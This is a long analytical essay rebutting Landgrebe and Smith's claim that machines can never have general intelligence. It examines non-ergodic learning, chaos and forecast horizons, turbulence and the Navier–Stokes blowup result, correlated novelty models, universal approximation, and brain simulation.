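Non-ergodicity can produce a distribution shift when developers train a program on one run and use it on another. For example, a program trained only on tosses of the heads coin will make badly wrong forecasts for the tails coin. Data from one person may not represent another for the same reason. Developers can reduce this problem by training on many runs, so that the program learns what kinds of coin there are and how to tell them apart.

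Long memory is another separate property. A process is Markovian if its present state contains everything about the past that helps to predict the next step. In the 2021 paper, Landgrebe and Smith describe the flight of a missile as Markovian and contrast logic systems of this sort with the "non-Markovian, erratic" rewards an animal meets. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) measures memory by the Markov order, which is the number of past steps an ideal forecaster has to consult. Independent tosses of a known coin have order 0, and a random string of 0s and 1s in which two 1s never occur in a row has order 1.

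Some simple processes have infinite order. One is the "Even process", a string in which the number of 1s between any two 0s is even. A forecaster may have to look back over any number of 1s to find the last 0, but only has to remember whether the number of 1s since then is odd or even. The process with two coins also has infinite order, since every toss is evidence about which coin is in use, but the number of heads minus the number of tails is a sufficient summary. Infinite order is therefore no obstacle to prediction when a short summary of the past is enough.

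### Ergodicity and the planets

Landgrebe and Smith hold that logic systems behave ergodically, and they give the solar system as an example of a logic system. This is hard to reconcile with mechanics. If each planet felt only the Sun's pull, it would follow the same ellipse forever and keep its own energy. The system would then never visit most of the states with the same total energy, so it would not be ergodic.

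The planets also pull on one another. The KAM theorem, named after the mathematicians Andrey Kolmogorov, Vladimir Arnold and Jürgen Moser, shows that most motions of a regular system survive very small disturbances in a slightly altered form. Each surviving motion stays on a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface in state space, and never visits the rest of the space. Frigg and Werndl therefore write that systems to which the theorem applies are not ergodic. Extending this work to planetary systems in general took decades. *On the Kolmogorov set for Many-Body Problems* (2013) credits Jacques Féjoz with the first complete proof, in 2004, that the set of regular planetary motions has a probability greater than zero.

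The theorem does not settle the question for the real planets because their masses are much too large for such results to apply directly (Laskar, 2012, *Is the Solar System stable?*). Jupiter has about a thousandth of the Sun's mass, whereas Frigg and Werndl quote an estimate that Moser's proof covers only disturbances below 10⁻⁴⁸ in appropriate units. Computer calculations show that the solar system is chaotic, and Laskar puts the limit of accurate prediction at a few tens of millions of years.

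Mogavero, Hoang and Laskar (2023), in *Timescales of Chaos in the Inner Solar System*, studied a model of the inner planets in which small errors grow by a factor of about 2.7 every 5 million years. They nevertheless found several quantities that remain nearly constant, and strong evidence that these keep the orbits within bounds over billions of years. This is strong evidence, though not proof, that the planets' motion is not ergodic over that period.

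Physicists usually illustrate ergodicity with a gas. Frigg and Werndl defend a version of Ludwig Boltzmann's idea that gases reach equilibrium because they are ergodic, or very nearly so. Landgrebe and Smith's everyday example of an ergodic system is a bottle of water in perfect equilibrium. Yet nobody can predict where a given molecule in the bottle will be tomorrow. Astronomers can predict where Jupiter will be, partly because planets stay within a small part of their state space, and a system that does so is not ergodic.

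One possible defence is that a planet's motion is ergodic on its own torus. This is true of a regular motion whose frequencies have no whole-number relation to one another, because such a motion covers the torus evenly. But the same defence applies to the two coins. The tosses of either coin alone are ergodic, and the process is non-ergodic only because it includes both possibilities.

### What a learner can do without ergodicity

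The mathematician John von Neumann showed that every stationary process is, like the coins, a mixture of ergodic processes, one of which is selected at random at the start. This result is called the ergodic decomposition. Shalizi and Kontorovich conclude from it that a learner should not worry about "inaccessible alternative dynamical systems", only about the future of the run that supplied the training data.

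They prove that the learner needs no extra data to allow for the mixture's non-ergodicity. Suppose that for each ergodic process in the mixture, s examples are enough to bring the observed error of every candidate predictor within ε of its long-run error, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Then s examples are also enough for the mixture, because the probability of failure is at most δ whichever process chance selects, and so the average of these probabilities is at most δ too. If 10,000 examples give a 95% chance that the observed and long-run errors differ by at most 0.02 for each component, they also do so for the mixture.

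The theorem holds only if the set of candidate predictors is not too flexible and one number s is enough for all the components. The second condition normally requires the components' dependence on the distant past to fade quickly enough. The theorem also applies only to the continuation of the same run. Within those limits, it undermines the 2021 paper's claim that samples from a non-ergodic process are never representative, because the samples can represent the component that the learner will go on dealing with, even though they do not represent the whole mixture. Shalizi and Kontorovich add that the mathematician Norbert Wiener used similar reasoning in 1956 to argue that weather forecasters do not need a full dynamical model of the weather.

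Hanneke (2017), in *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible*, also does not assume stationarity. In his setting, a learner sees a series of inputs with the correct answers, which come from a fixed but unknown rule. The learner succeeds if, whatever the rule is, its average error on later inputs approaches zero as the training data increase. Hanneke proves that this is possible exactly when the inputs satisfy a condition that in effect limits novelty. The condition is that for any series of regions, each inside the one before and with no input belonging to all of them, the long-run share of inputs that fall in each region must shrink to zero along the series.

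The infinite sequence of inputs 1, 2, 3, 4, … fails this condition. If A₁₀ contains 10 and all higher numbers, A₁₁ contains 11 and all higher numbers, and so on, then no number is in every region, yet for any region one chooses, all the inputs from some point on fall in it. Since every input is new and f* can be any rule, the earlier answers need not give any information about the later ones. All stationary processes satisfy the condition, ergodic or not, and so do some non-stationary ones.

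Hanneke's condition comes closer than non-ergodicity to what Landgrebe and Smith need. If human life kept producing new situations without slowing down, and the right response to each bore no relation to earlier ones, no learner could cope. But novelty alone does not justify this conclusion, because Hanneke requires the learner to succeed for every possible rule. If a learner knows that f* depends only on whether a number is odd or even, one example of each is enough to answer correctly for all later numbers, even if every number is new.

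Hanneke also constructs a single method that succeeds on every process where such success is possible. The method must keep adjusting to new inputs after training, but it doesn't need the correct answers to them. When the inputs range over a continuum, no method that stops adjusting after training can match this. He also shows that if there are infinitely many possible inputs, no statistical test can reliably determine whether a process is learnable. Observation alone therefore cannot establish whether the human environment is learnable in his sense. His theorems assume that the rule linking inputs to answers never changes and that the answers contain no noise, whereas the right reply to a remark may depend on who is speaking and in what year.

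Riechers and colleagues apply these ideas to language models, which developers train to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in texts by many authors on many subjects. Because a single text is not typical of the whole collection, the collection is a non-ergodic source, like a bag of different coins. If the source is stationary, the ideal forecaster's average uncertainty about the next token never increases as more of the text becomes available. A model that predicts well must therefore adapt its predictions to the text so far without changing its parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning.

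To test this, they trained transformers, the type of network used in most language models, on sequences of coin tosses. Each sequence came from a single coin drawn from a bag of N coins with evenly spaced biases. During training, the networks' errors approached the curve the theory predicted. When the bag holds very many coins, the remaining uncertainty from not knowing the coin is about 1/(2ℓ) after ℓ tosses, in the natural unit of information, so it halves whenever the number of tosses doubles. When the researchers presented a fair coin, the error rose at first, because the early tosses made a biased coin look likely, and then fell.

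A further experiment used artificial texts that mentioned either Mr Dursley or Mr Wonka. After a name had appeared once, the trained network predicted it with high confidence the next time "Mr" came up. These tasks are far simpler than conversation, but they show that networks can learn from a non-ergodic source and then identify which part of it a sequence comes from. The theory covers only new sequences from the same mixture as the training data, so it gives no guarantee about how a network trained on coin tosses will perform on rolls of a die.

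### What no theorem guarantees

No theorem guarantees that a learner will perform well under every possible distribution shift. According to *Characterizing predictable classes of processes* (2009), no predictor has an error that goes to zero for every process. A predictor can succeed if the process belongs to a suitable known class, such as a list of candidates that it can weigh against one another, as the forecaster did with the two coins.

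A small example shows why a general guarantee is impossible. Suppose every training input is a number below 100, labelled "high" if it is above 50 and "low" otherwise. One possible rule gives "high" for all numbers above 100, and another gives "low" for them. Both rules produce the same training data, so whatever the learner answers for 150 will be wrong under one of them.

Researchers can obtain a guarantee if they relax the task. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) argues that learning with arbitrary test examples is possible only if the learner is allowed to decline to answer and has access to the test inputs. In *Beyond Perturbations* (2020), Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues prove that a learner with these two allowances can keep its error rate low even if an adversary chooses the test inputs. Their method declines few inputs of the kind it was trained on,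 but it may decline everything unfamiliar. That is workable for a spam filter, which can pass odd messages on to a person, but a parrot that refused every unfamiliar fruit after the storm might starve.

These negative results do not depend on the learner being a computer. The learning rules in Hanneke's theorems can be almost any functions from past data to predictions, including ones that involve chance or that no computer could calculate. A person who knew only the numbers below 100 would be no better than a computer at answering for 150. People may have useful expectations about which rules are likely, but those expectations help only if the world happens to fit them.

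Landgrebe and Smith write that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. They do not prove that the brain will always respond adequately, and the phrase leaves out what people gain from evolution and years of experience. Their own examples show that animals sometimes fail to do so. The housefly cannot adapt to the window pane, and in the 2021 paper they mention specialised species that die outside their usual environment. They also accept there that people regularly fail in conversation, though in different ways from machines.

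People may still handle unfamiliar situations much better than machines do. That would be a measurable difference in performance under particular shifts. The authors' definition of AGI requires a machine only to cope about as well as people do, so the lack of a guarantee for machines cannot by itself rule out AGI unless people have such a guarantee.

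## Theorems on chaos and changing state spaces

The theorems on learning apply to working out a system's behaviour from past data, but chaos limits forecasts even for someone who has the exact equations. The book's remark about approximations that deviate exponentially from reality, which Rapaport singled out, seems to concern this limit. In their 2021 paper, Landgrebe and Smith likewise write that weather, climate and epidemic models get worse over time because the effects that prevent exact modelling grow exponentially in importance.

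### The forecast horizon

In 1963 the American meteorologist Edward Lorenz published three equations that give a very simplified picture of a fluid above a source of heat:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z.

Here x is the speed at which the fluid circulates, and y and z describe differences in temperature. The equations are deterministic, but two nearby states move apart, on average, in proportion to e^(λt), where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is about 0.906. The Lyapunov time is 1/λ, or about 1.1 time units, and in that time a small error grows by a factor of about 2.7.

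Suppose the starting state is wrong by δ₀ and the user can accept an error of up to Δ. The forecast is useful until δ₀e^(λT) reaches Δ, which gives a forecast horizon of

T ≈ (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ₀).

In Lorenz's system, x swings between roughly −20 and 20, so an error of 1 is tolerable for many purposes. With that tolerance, a starting error of one millionth gives a horizon of 13.8/0.906, or about 15 time units. A starting error a thousand times smaller extends the horizon only to about 23. Doubling it from 15 to 30 requires reducing the starting error from a millionth to a millionth of a millionth.

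The formula is approximate, because errors grow faster in some parts of the state space than in others and stop growing once they are as large as the system's own swings. It still shows the flaw in the book's remark, since an approximation of a chaotic system eventually fails but can be as accurate as anyone needs before the horizon. The limit applies equally to people, programs that solve equations and learned predictors.

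A system that keeps observing its surroundings can also replace an old forecast before it becomes too inaccurate. If someone measures the state of Lorenz's system to within a millionth at every time unit, the typical error grows to only about 2.5 millionths before the next measurement. A foraging parrot constantly looks where it is going, so it has little need to forecast its exact position a week ahead. Chaos is a serious obstacle for an engineer who must know far in advance what one particular system will do, but a much smaller one when the engineer's machine can correct its course.

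### Shadowing

Computers round numbers off, so a program that simulates a chaotic system makes a small error at almost every step, and each error grows. Beyond the horizon, the output no longer approximates the path the user asked for, but it may still be close to another path the system could take. The shadowing lemma, which Dmitri Anosov and Rufus Bowen developed in the 1960s and 1970s, guarantees this for one class of chaotic systems.

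For example, one simple rule doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops any whole part, so that 0.8 becomes 0.6. The correct path from 0.1 is 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6. If a computer makes an error of 0.001 at the first step and none after that, it produces 0.201, 0.402, 0.804, 0.608, and by the ninth step it is wrong by about 0.26. Yet a correct calculation starting at 0.1005 would give exactly the same numbers as the computer from the first step onwards.

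The same is true if the computer makes an error of up to 0.001 at every step. Working backwards turns doubling into halving, so later errors require smaller and smaller corrections to the starting point. These corrections add up to at most 0.001 × (½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …), which is 0.001, so some true path stays within 0.001 of the computed one forever.

Shadowing helps someone who wants to know how such systems behave, but not a forecaster who wants to know where this particular system will be. In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, Simon similarly writes that nobody can say long in advance which houses a hurricane will hit, but that a model can generate a hurricane that behaves as hurricanes do.

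The lemma requires every direction in the state space, apart from the direction of motion itself, to stretch or shrink at some fixed minimum rate. Many systems, including Lorenz's, do not meet this condition. Mathematicians have nevertheless used computers to prove that shadows exist for long stretches of the Lorenz system's paths. Shadowing fails worst when the number of stretching directions changes along a path, because a computed path may then soon have no true path near it. Nobody has shown that a detailed model of a brain would meet the lemma's condition.

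Even where a shadow exists, it follows the equations in the computer, so it may not resemble anything in nature if those equations are wrong. It may also be unusual among the paths the equations allow. For example, standard computer arithmetic stores 0.1 as a fraction with denominator 2⁵⁵, so the doubling rule takes it to exactly 0 after 55 steps, where it stays. Every step is correct for the stored number, but almost all other starting points would wander between 0 and 1 forever. Modellers therefore also have to compare a simulation's averages with measurements.

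### Turbulence

The book's main example is turbulence, the irregular swirling of a fast-moving fluid. Rapaport quotes the book's claim that nobody can model turbulence in a way that lets us compute its flows, although it is "one of the very simplest sorts of complex systems". If mathematics cannot model turbulence, the argument goes, it should be far less able to model the brain.

Physicists have had the equations since the nineteenth century. For a fluid of constant density with velocity u, pressure p (divided by the density), viscosity ν and an outside force f, the Navier–Stokes equations are

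∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p = νΔu + f

∇·u = 0.

The first equation applies Newton's second law to each small parcel of fluid, with νΔu as the friction, and the second keeps the parcel's volume constant. Computers can solve these equations down to the smallest eddies if the flow is not too turbulent. Turbulence is usually gauged by the Reynolds number, which is speed times size divided by viscosity. The computing needed for a full simulation rises roughly as the cube of this number, so a Reynolds number ten times higher needs about a thousand times as much. For an aircraft or the atmosphere, modellers compute the large eddies and approximate the effect of the small ones.

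Theory also provides some averages for turbulent flow. The hopes that Landgrebe and Smith say researchers abandoned came from Kolmogorov's 1941 work, but one result of that work is still standard. It concerns the difference between the velocities at two points, measured along the line joining them. In an idealised flow that looks statistically the same in every direction, the average cube of this difference is −(4/5)εr, where r is the distance between the points and ε is the rate at which each kilogram of fluid loses energy. The law holds when r is much smaller than the largest eddies and much larger than the smallest.

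No general theory yields all the averages without a simulation. Finding one is difficult because the equations multiply velocities together, and the average of a product is not the product of the averages. If the speed is 1 for half the time and 3 for the other half, its average is 2. The square of that average is 4, but the average of the squared speed is 5. An equation for the average velocity therefore contains the unknown average of a product of two velocities. The equation for that average contains averages of products of three velocities, and so on without end. Engineers end the sequence with approximations that work for some flows and not for others.

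Even some of the best-established facts about turbulence lack a proof. Experiments show that turbulent flows keep losing energy at about the same rate however small the viscosity becomes, even though friction is what turns their energy into heat. According to *Mathematical Theorems on Turbulence* (2026), this looks so robust that researchers call it the zeroth law of turbulence, although turbulence away from walls may be an exception. *Extreme flows* (2026) still classes the law as empirical, because the best proven bounds allow it but don't establish it. *Extreme flows* also describes a 2025 re-examination of simulations, which suggested that the rate of loss declines slowly as the viscosity falls. Mathematicians have had more success with flows they design themselves. *Anomalous Dissipation at Onsager-Critical Regularity* (2025) credits Bruè and De Lellis with constructing three-dimensional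 flows, with an outside force, that keep losing energy as the viscosity approaches zero.

Until 2026 nobody knew whether the equations always have a smooth solution. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that they do not, which an internal AI system found in September and another model put into the proof-checking language Lean. A fluid at rest, under a smooth force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time while its energy stays finite. In November, Lei and Ren (2026), in *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*, gave a simpler argument. In their solution, the speed at the centre of a vortex is proportional to

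(1 − t)^(−(1+δ)/2),

where t = 1 is the moment of breakdown and δ is a positive number below 1/200. Whenever the time left falls to a hundredth of what it was, the speed rises slightly more than tenfold. Meanwhile the fast core becomes ten times thinner and almost ten times shorter, so its volume falls to about a thousandth and its energy to about a tenth. Lei and Ren add that Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster have announced a breakdown that needs no outside force.

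This result gives the complex-systems argument a little support, because it shows that the standard equations of fluid motion cannot describe every flow for all time. But Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out that real fluids consist of molecules, so the breakdown has no immediate practical consequences. The proof also concerns a very special vortex and gives no theory of ordinary turbulence. *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (Brumfiel, 2026) reported that mathematicians were not learning much from the proof.

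The proof also weakens one of the authors' reasons for pessimism. They rely on the verdict of earlier physicists and on the lack of any promising proposal in current mathematics. But a group of AI agents took 88 hours to settle a question that had been open for about 90 years, which shows that a long history of failure is a poor guide to what mathematicians will achieve next with AI. The result is not the revolution that the authors say modelling the brain would need, because the agents found a limitation of the equations rather than a way to solve them.

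A stronger point in the authors' favour is that turbulence may be harder to forecast than ordinary chaos. In Lorenz's three equations, a better measurement always buys a longer forecast. In 1969 Lorenz argued that this may not hold for a flow with eddies of every size, because small eddies change faster than large ones. On Kolmogorov's theory, an eddy half as wide turns over in about 0.63 of the time. Suppose an error needs one turnover time to spread from eddies of one size to eddies twice as wide. If the largest eddies turn over in a time τ, an error in infinitely small eddies reaches them after

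τ × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) ≈ 2.7τ.

No improvement in measurement could then extend the forecast beyond 2.7τ. *Beyond chaos* (2025) discusses the extreme form of this behaviour, which physicists call spontaneous stochasticity. Lorenz's reasoning is not a theorem about real fluids, in which viscosity smooths out the smallest eddies, but it comes closer than the three-variable system to a limit that better data could not remove. It applies to forecasts of one particular flow and leaves open how well a model can reproduce the averages.

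Rapaport accepts for the sake of argument that turbulence resists computation, but doubts that this prevents people from finding another method that yields similar behaviour. He then asks what turbulence has to do with cognition. In 2024 Landgrebe and Smith answered that the blood vessels that keep neurons working are full of turbulence, and that the spread of electric currents in the brain, which they call a major foundation of consciousness, has characteristics of turbulence at the smallest scale. They added that nobody has even the beginnings of a mathematical model of these things.

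The part about blood is weak. OpenAI mentions the study of blood flow as one of the standard uses of the Navier–Stokes equations. Flow in a pipe usually becomes turbulent only at Reynolds numbers above about 2,000. The Reynolds number in a capillary is about 0.002, because the capillary is less than a hundredth of a millimetre wide and blood moves through it at about a millimetre a second. Turbulence can occur in large arteries, but it would matter here only if it affected what the neurons compute. A laptop would overheat without its fan, and the fan makes the air turbulent, but nobody needs a model of that air to predict what a spreadsheet will show.

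The electric currents are more relevant, since neurons use them to send signals. If these currents behave like a turbulent fluid, nobody can forecast their exact pattern for long. That would rule out a machine that copies one person's brain activity moment by moment. It would rule out human-level machine intelligence only if thinking depends on the exact pattern rather than on features that a good model could reproduce, and the authors' answer does not show that it does.

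### Systems that gain new variables

Landgrebe and Smith's objection about changing state spaces does not depend on growing errors. It matters more now that they have dropped chaos from their 2026 list but kept the lack of a stable state space. In their 2021 paper, they argue that every model needs a space in which to define its variables. When a system keeps changing its variables, they write, "there is no coordinate space over which models can be defined". The model's errors can then become huge quite suddenly, when new elements evolve.

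They count weather forecasts among their examples. But Lorenz's system always has the same three variables and still can't be forecast far ahead, so a failed forecast does not show that a system's state space has changed.

A model also does not need a fixed number of variables. In a model of a shop, for example, each customer might add one variable, the time that customer has been waiting. The state is then a list of waiting times, which grows when someone comes in and shrinks when someone leaves. The modeller can use the set of all such lists, of any length, as the state space, which stays fixed while the number of variables changes. Suppose ten customers an hour arrive at random and one assistant can serve twelve an hour on average, with exponentially distributed service times. The modeller can calculate that the shop holds 10/(12 − 10) = 5 customers on average without knowing who they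 will be.

A similar reply applies to the example of a child learning to walk. The child's hips and knees exist before she takes a step, so a modeller could include their angles from the start. The objection is stronger when a new kind of thing appears that nobody had a variable for, such as a newly coined word. Mathematicians can partly deal with this problem by giving each new type a label when it appears.

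Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good devised one such method during their wartime work on codes. Suppose a naturalist has recorded 1,000 insects, and 60 species appear in the records exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next insect belongs to an unrecorded species is

(number of types seen once)/(number of observations) = 60/1,000 = 6%.

To see why, we can pick one of the 1,000 records at random and pretend it came last. It would have recorded a new species only if no other record shows that species, which is true of 60 records. The naturalist does not need to list the missing species or even guess how many there are.

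The estimate assumes that the order of the observations does not affect their probabilities. This holds for some non-ergodic processes, such as picking a coin at random and tossing it forever, but not for a changing world. If the naturalist walks from a meadow into a forest, far more than 6% of the next insects may be new.

In *The dynamics of correlated novelties* (2014), Tria, Loreto, Servedio and Strogatz model a process in which one novelty makes others possible, as when a listener discovers a band and then meets the musicians who influenced it. Their model is an urn of coloured balls. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds ρ more of the same colour, so familiar colours become more common. If the colour has never been drawn before, the person also adds ν + 1 balls in colours new to the urn.

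Take ρ = 2 and ν = 1, and begin with one red and one blue ball. If the first draw is red, the person returns the ball and adds two more red ones. Since red had not come up before, a green and a yellow ball go in as well. The urn now holds six balls, three of them in colours that nobody has drawn, so the chance of a novelty on the next draw is ½. In general, if the urn starts with N₀ balls of different colours and t draws have produced D colours, the chance that the next colour is new is

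(N₀ + νD)/(N₀ + (ν + 1)D + ρt).

When ν is smaller than ρ, this chance falls towards zero, and D grows roughly as t^(ν/ρ). With ν = 1 and ρ = 2, D grows as the square root of t, so a hundred times as many draws yield about ten times as many colours. Tria and colleagues found this kind of slowing growth in the words of written texts, in the music people listened to online and in edits to Wikipedia. When ν is larger than ρ, the share of draws that bring a new colour approaches (ν − ρ)/(ν + 1), which is one half for ν = 3 and ρ = 1.

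If ν is smaller than ρ, the colours satisfy Hanneke's condition on novelty, so a learner could eventually answer almost all questions about them correctly, whatever fixed rule links colours to answers. If ν is larger, they violate the condition. We can't tell which case a system resembles just from the fact that it keeps acquiring new elements.

Both methods predict how often something new will appear, but not what it will be. A new colour from the urn is only a label, with no properties from which anyone could work out how to respond. Estimating that 6% of the fruits a parrot finds will be unfamiliar does not help it open a hard husk. So the authors' objection could still hold, as could the claim of some biologists that nobody can list evolution's possibilities in advance. But the parrot does not predict the fruit either. It opens the husk with abilities it already has, and a machine would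 likewise need abilities that carry over to things its designers never listed.

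## Theorems on what computers can simulate

A parrot's brain is a physical object, and the way the parrot opens an unfamiliar fruit is a physical process. Critics of the book argue that a computer could therefore do the same, based on two general results: a theorem about neural networks and a principle about physics. In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith deny that either result counts against the book.

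### Universal approximation

In 1989 George Cybenko and, independently, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved that a very simple kind of neural network can imitate any continuous function as closely as one likes, provided the inputs stay within a bounded region. A function is continuous if its output never jumps. The network computes

g(x) = C·σ(Ax + b).

Here x is the list of inputs. Each of the network's k hidden units takes a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights from A, adds a number from b and applies the same fixed curve σ. C then combines the k results into the output. Suppose σ is continuous but not a polynomial. For every continuous function f on a closed and bounded set K, and every tolerance ε above zero, there are a number k and values of A, b and C such that

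‖f(x) − g(x)‖ < ε for every x in K.

Take f(x) = x² for inputs between 0 and 1, and let σ turn negative numbers into 0 and leave the rest alone. Ten units are enough to keep the error to 0.0025 or less:

g(x) = 0.1σ(x) + 0.2[σ(x − 0.1) + σ(x − 0.2) + … + σ(x − 0.9)].

The graph of g consists of ten straight pieces that meet the curve at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. With twenty units, the largest error falls to about 0.0006.

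The theorem does not cover functions whose output jumps, such as a spam filter's verdict. *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* (2024) describes the usual design of such classifiers, in which a continuous network calculates features of the input and a simple final step turns them into a verdict.

Critics infer from the theorem that if intelligent behaviour is a function from what a creature senses to what it does, some large enough network would behave intelligently. In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, Simon calls the theorem a remarkable achievement and complains that the book sometimes treats it as a limitation, as if it showed that networks can only fit curves. Landgrebe and Smith now accept that "representational capacity is not the bottleneck", but they object to the inference because of three restrictions on the theorem.

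They correctly point out, first, that the universal approximation theorem proves that suitable parameters exist but does not show that training on finite data will find them. The ten weights above were easy to choose because the formula for f was known, whereas developers have only a sample of inputs and outputs. Barron's theorem, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) contrasts with universal approximation, gives the size of network needed for one well-behaved class of functions, where the squared error falls in proportion to 1/k. It also proves only that such networks exist, not that training will find them.

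Finding a network that approximates a function f can be far harder than showing that one exists. *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning* (2021) shows that if all we know about f is that networks approximate it well, any method of learning it from samples needs a sample count that grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^d to guarantee an error below ε everywhere, where d is the number of inputs. With ten inputs, reducing ε to a tenth of its value multiplies this bound by ten billion. *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (Malach and Yehudai, 2021) gives examples of functions that deep networks can express efficiently but cannot learn efficiently.

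*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) gives a positive result. It considers families of yes-or-no functions that some algorithm can learn to predict better than chance with a manageable amount of time, memory and data. For any such family, one can construct a network of manageable size that reaches the same accuracy through ordinary step-by-step training, though the network may have to be specially designed. The result still suggests that these difficulties are not peculiar to neural networks. If an efficient program of any kind could learn what a parrot learns, a suitable network could learn it too. Landgrebe and Smith would deny that any program could, but they need a separate argument for that.

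They next argue that the theorem covers only fixed functions on bounded domains, while complex systems have open and shifting domains. The ten-unit network shows how an approximation can fail outside those bounds. Given an input of 2, it produces 2.9 instead of 4, and given 10, it produces 18.1 instead of 100. But a creature's senses supply a bounded set of inputs even if its world has no bounds. A camera with a million pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, can only produce points in one closed and bounded set with a million dimensions. Even a picture of a fruit that nobody has seen before is a point in that set.

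The camera's images also have the same million variables when new kinds of things appear in front of it. This weakens Landgrebe and Smith's 2021 argument that changing variables leave no space on which to define a model, at least when the model is of an agent's responses rather than of the world. Training data cover almost none of the possible images, but this is again the problem of finding the right network.

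Finally, they object that the theorem presupposes a stable mapping from inputs to outputs, which non-ergodicity calls into question. Yet a response that changes over time can still be a fixed function of a longer list of inputs. The correct answer to "Who is the president?" changes, but it depends in a fixed way on the country and the date. Nor does non-ergodicity remove the mapping. In the example of the heads coin and the tails coin, the best forecast is a fixed function of d, the number of heads so far minus the number of tails:

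chance of heads = (0.9 × 9^d + 0.1)/(9^d + 1).

This gives 50% when d is 0, 82% when d is 1 and 89% when d is 2. A stable target is missing only if the right response depends on something the inputs contain no information about, and a person with the same inputs would lack that information too.

### From physics to a simulated brain

The other argument begins with the Church–Turing thesis, named after Alan Turing and the logician Alonzo Church. According to this thesis, a Turing machine can compute any function that an idealised person could compute by following a mechanical procedure. In 1985 the British physicist David Deutsch proposed a stronger, physical version, now known as the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, which states that a universal computing machine operating by finite means can perfectly simulate every finitely realisable physical system. Deutsch showed that Turing machines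 do not meet this standard for quantum systems, and he described a universal quantum computer that would. An ordinary computer can approximate a quantum system, but the resources needed rise steeply as the system grows. A general description of 50 particles with two states each takes 2⁵⁰ numbers, or about a thousand million million.

Landgrebe and Smith set out the argument against them in three steps:

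1. The human brain is a finitely realisable physical system.
2. It changes over time according to physical laws. In quantum mechanics, the state of a closed system after a time t is its starting state multiplied by U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ), where H, the Hamiltonian, represents the system's energy and ħ is a constant of nature.
3. By the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, a universal quantum computer can simulate this change to any precision.

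It would follow that a brain could in principle be simulated. Since a brain is not a closed system, the simulation would also have to include the brain's surroundings or supply their effects.

Landgrebe and Smith reply that the principle is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem. They add that modern physics does not support it, because physicists have only very incomplete models of nature, which mostly suit artificial or idealised settings. The first point is right, so critics cannot claim to have proved that a brain can be simulated. The second is weaker, because gaps in physicists' models do not show that any natural process is impossible for a computer to simulate. Because Landgrebe and Smith claim that no machine will ever have general intelligence, a critic needs only to show that the question is open. The reviewer at Astral Codex Ten cited the principle as one reason to think it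 an open question whether Turing machines can emulate general intelligence.

Their second reply is that even if a computer could run the calculation, nobody could obtain the inputs, which are the Hamiltonian and the starting state of some 10²⁶ particles. The figure is about right, since 1.4 kilograms of water contains 1.4 × 10²⁶ atoms. One byte per atom would fill a hundred trillion one-terabyte drives, and the full quantum state would take vastly more. And no series of measurements on a single object can reveal its complete quantum state.

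This reply works against the three steps as a plan for building a brain. But such a plan would record far more detail than most emulations need. A pocket calculator contains more than 10²⁴ atoms, and programmers emulate one from its circuit design without measuring any of them. Defenders of the complex-systems argument would answer that a calculator is a logic system. Indeed, nobody yet knows which details of a brain a modeller could leave out, and the principle does not help with that question because it concerns simulations that leave nothing out.

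Finally, they reply that even an exact simulation of one brain would not be a predictive model of an open environment, because it would follow a single trajectory of a non-ergodic system.

This matters for forecasting, but hardly at all for building an intelligent system. Each person's brain also follows a single trajectory. If engineers connected an exact simulation of an engineer's brain to a camera and a keyboard, it would soon diverge from the original because it would receive different inputs, but it could still design a bridge. Similarly, a taxi driver who moves to another city ends up on a different trajectory without becoming less intelligent.

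The reply is also hard to reconcile with what the authors wrote in 2024. Simon had said their argument assumed that, if brains are computers, people can cope only by modelling some of the complex systems around them. They answered that this premise was false and that the book contained no such argument. Yet in 2026 they object that a simulated brain would not be a predictive model of its surroundings. The book's argument is about emulating the human neurocognitive system, which an exact simulation would do by definition.

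### Can a program model only logic systems?

The book also contains a short deductive argument, on page 116, which Simon quotes at length. If it is sound, the case against machine intelligence doesn't need any of these practical difficulties. A model can run on a computer only if it corresponds to an algorithm built from the basic recursive functions, which Church used to define computation and which start from operations as simple as adding 1. The book infers that such a model is "always a model of a logic system", even when people use it to approximate a complex one. The running program is a process of the computer, which is itself a logic system, and is not part of the complex system it approximates.

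Simon answers that the argument confuses two kinds of model. A concrete model, or mock-up, represents a thing by sharing its physical character, and in this sense every system is a perfect model of itself. A mathematical model can represent something quite unlike the object that carries it, as a flat map shows the heights of mountains with contour lines. A running program is a process in a logic system, but that does not mean it can represent only logic systems.

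His example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970. It takes place on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. All other cells die or stay dead. A row of three live cells alternates between horizontal and vertical, but the five-cell R-pentomino takes 1,103 steps to stabilise. In general, one has to run the game to find out what a pattern will do. No program can determine for every starting pattern whether it will die out, because patterns in the game can carry out any computation and the halting problem therefore applies to them.

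In 2024 Landgrebe and Smith replied that the Game of Life does not model complex systems, because nobody can model a complex system mathematically. Its output only resembles theirs in some respects, they wrote, just as a logic system can generate Penrose's tiling, whose pattern never repeats. ChatGPT's output likewise resembles that of a human mind to some extent, but this does not make ChatGPT a complex system.

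They can fairly call the Game of Life a logic system, since its cells and rules never change. But their reason is premise B2, which the argument on page 116 was supposed to establish. They also address whether a program can be a complex system, while Simon's point was about whether a program can represent one.

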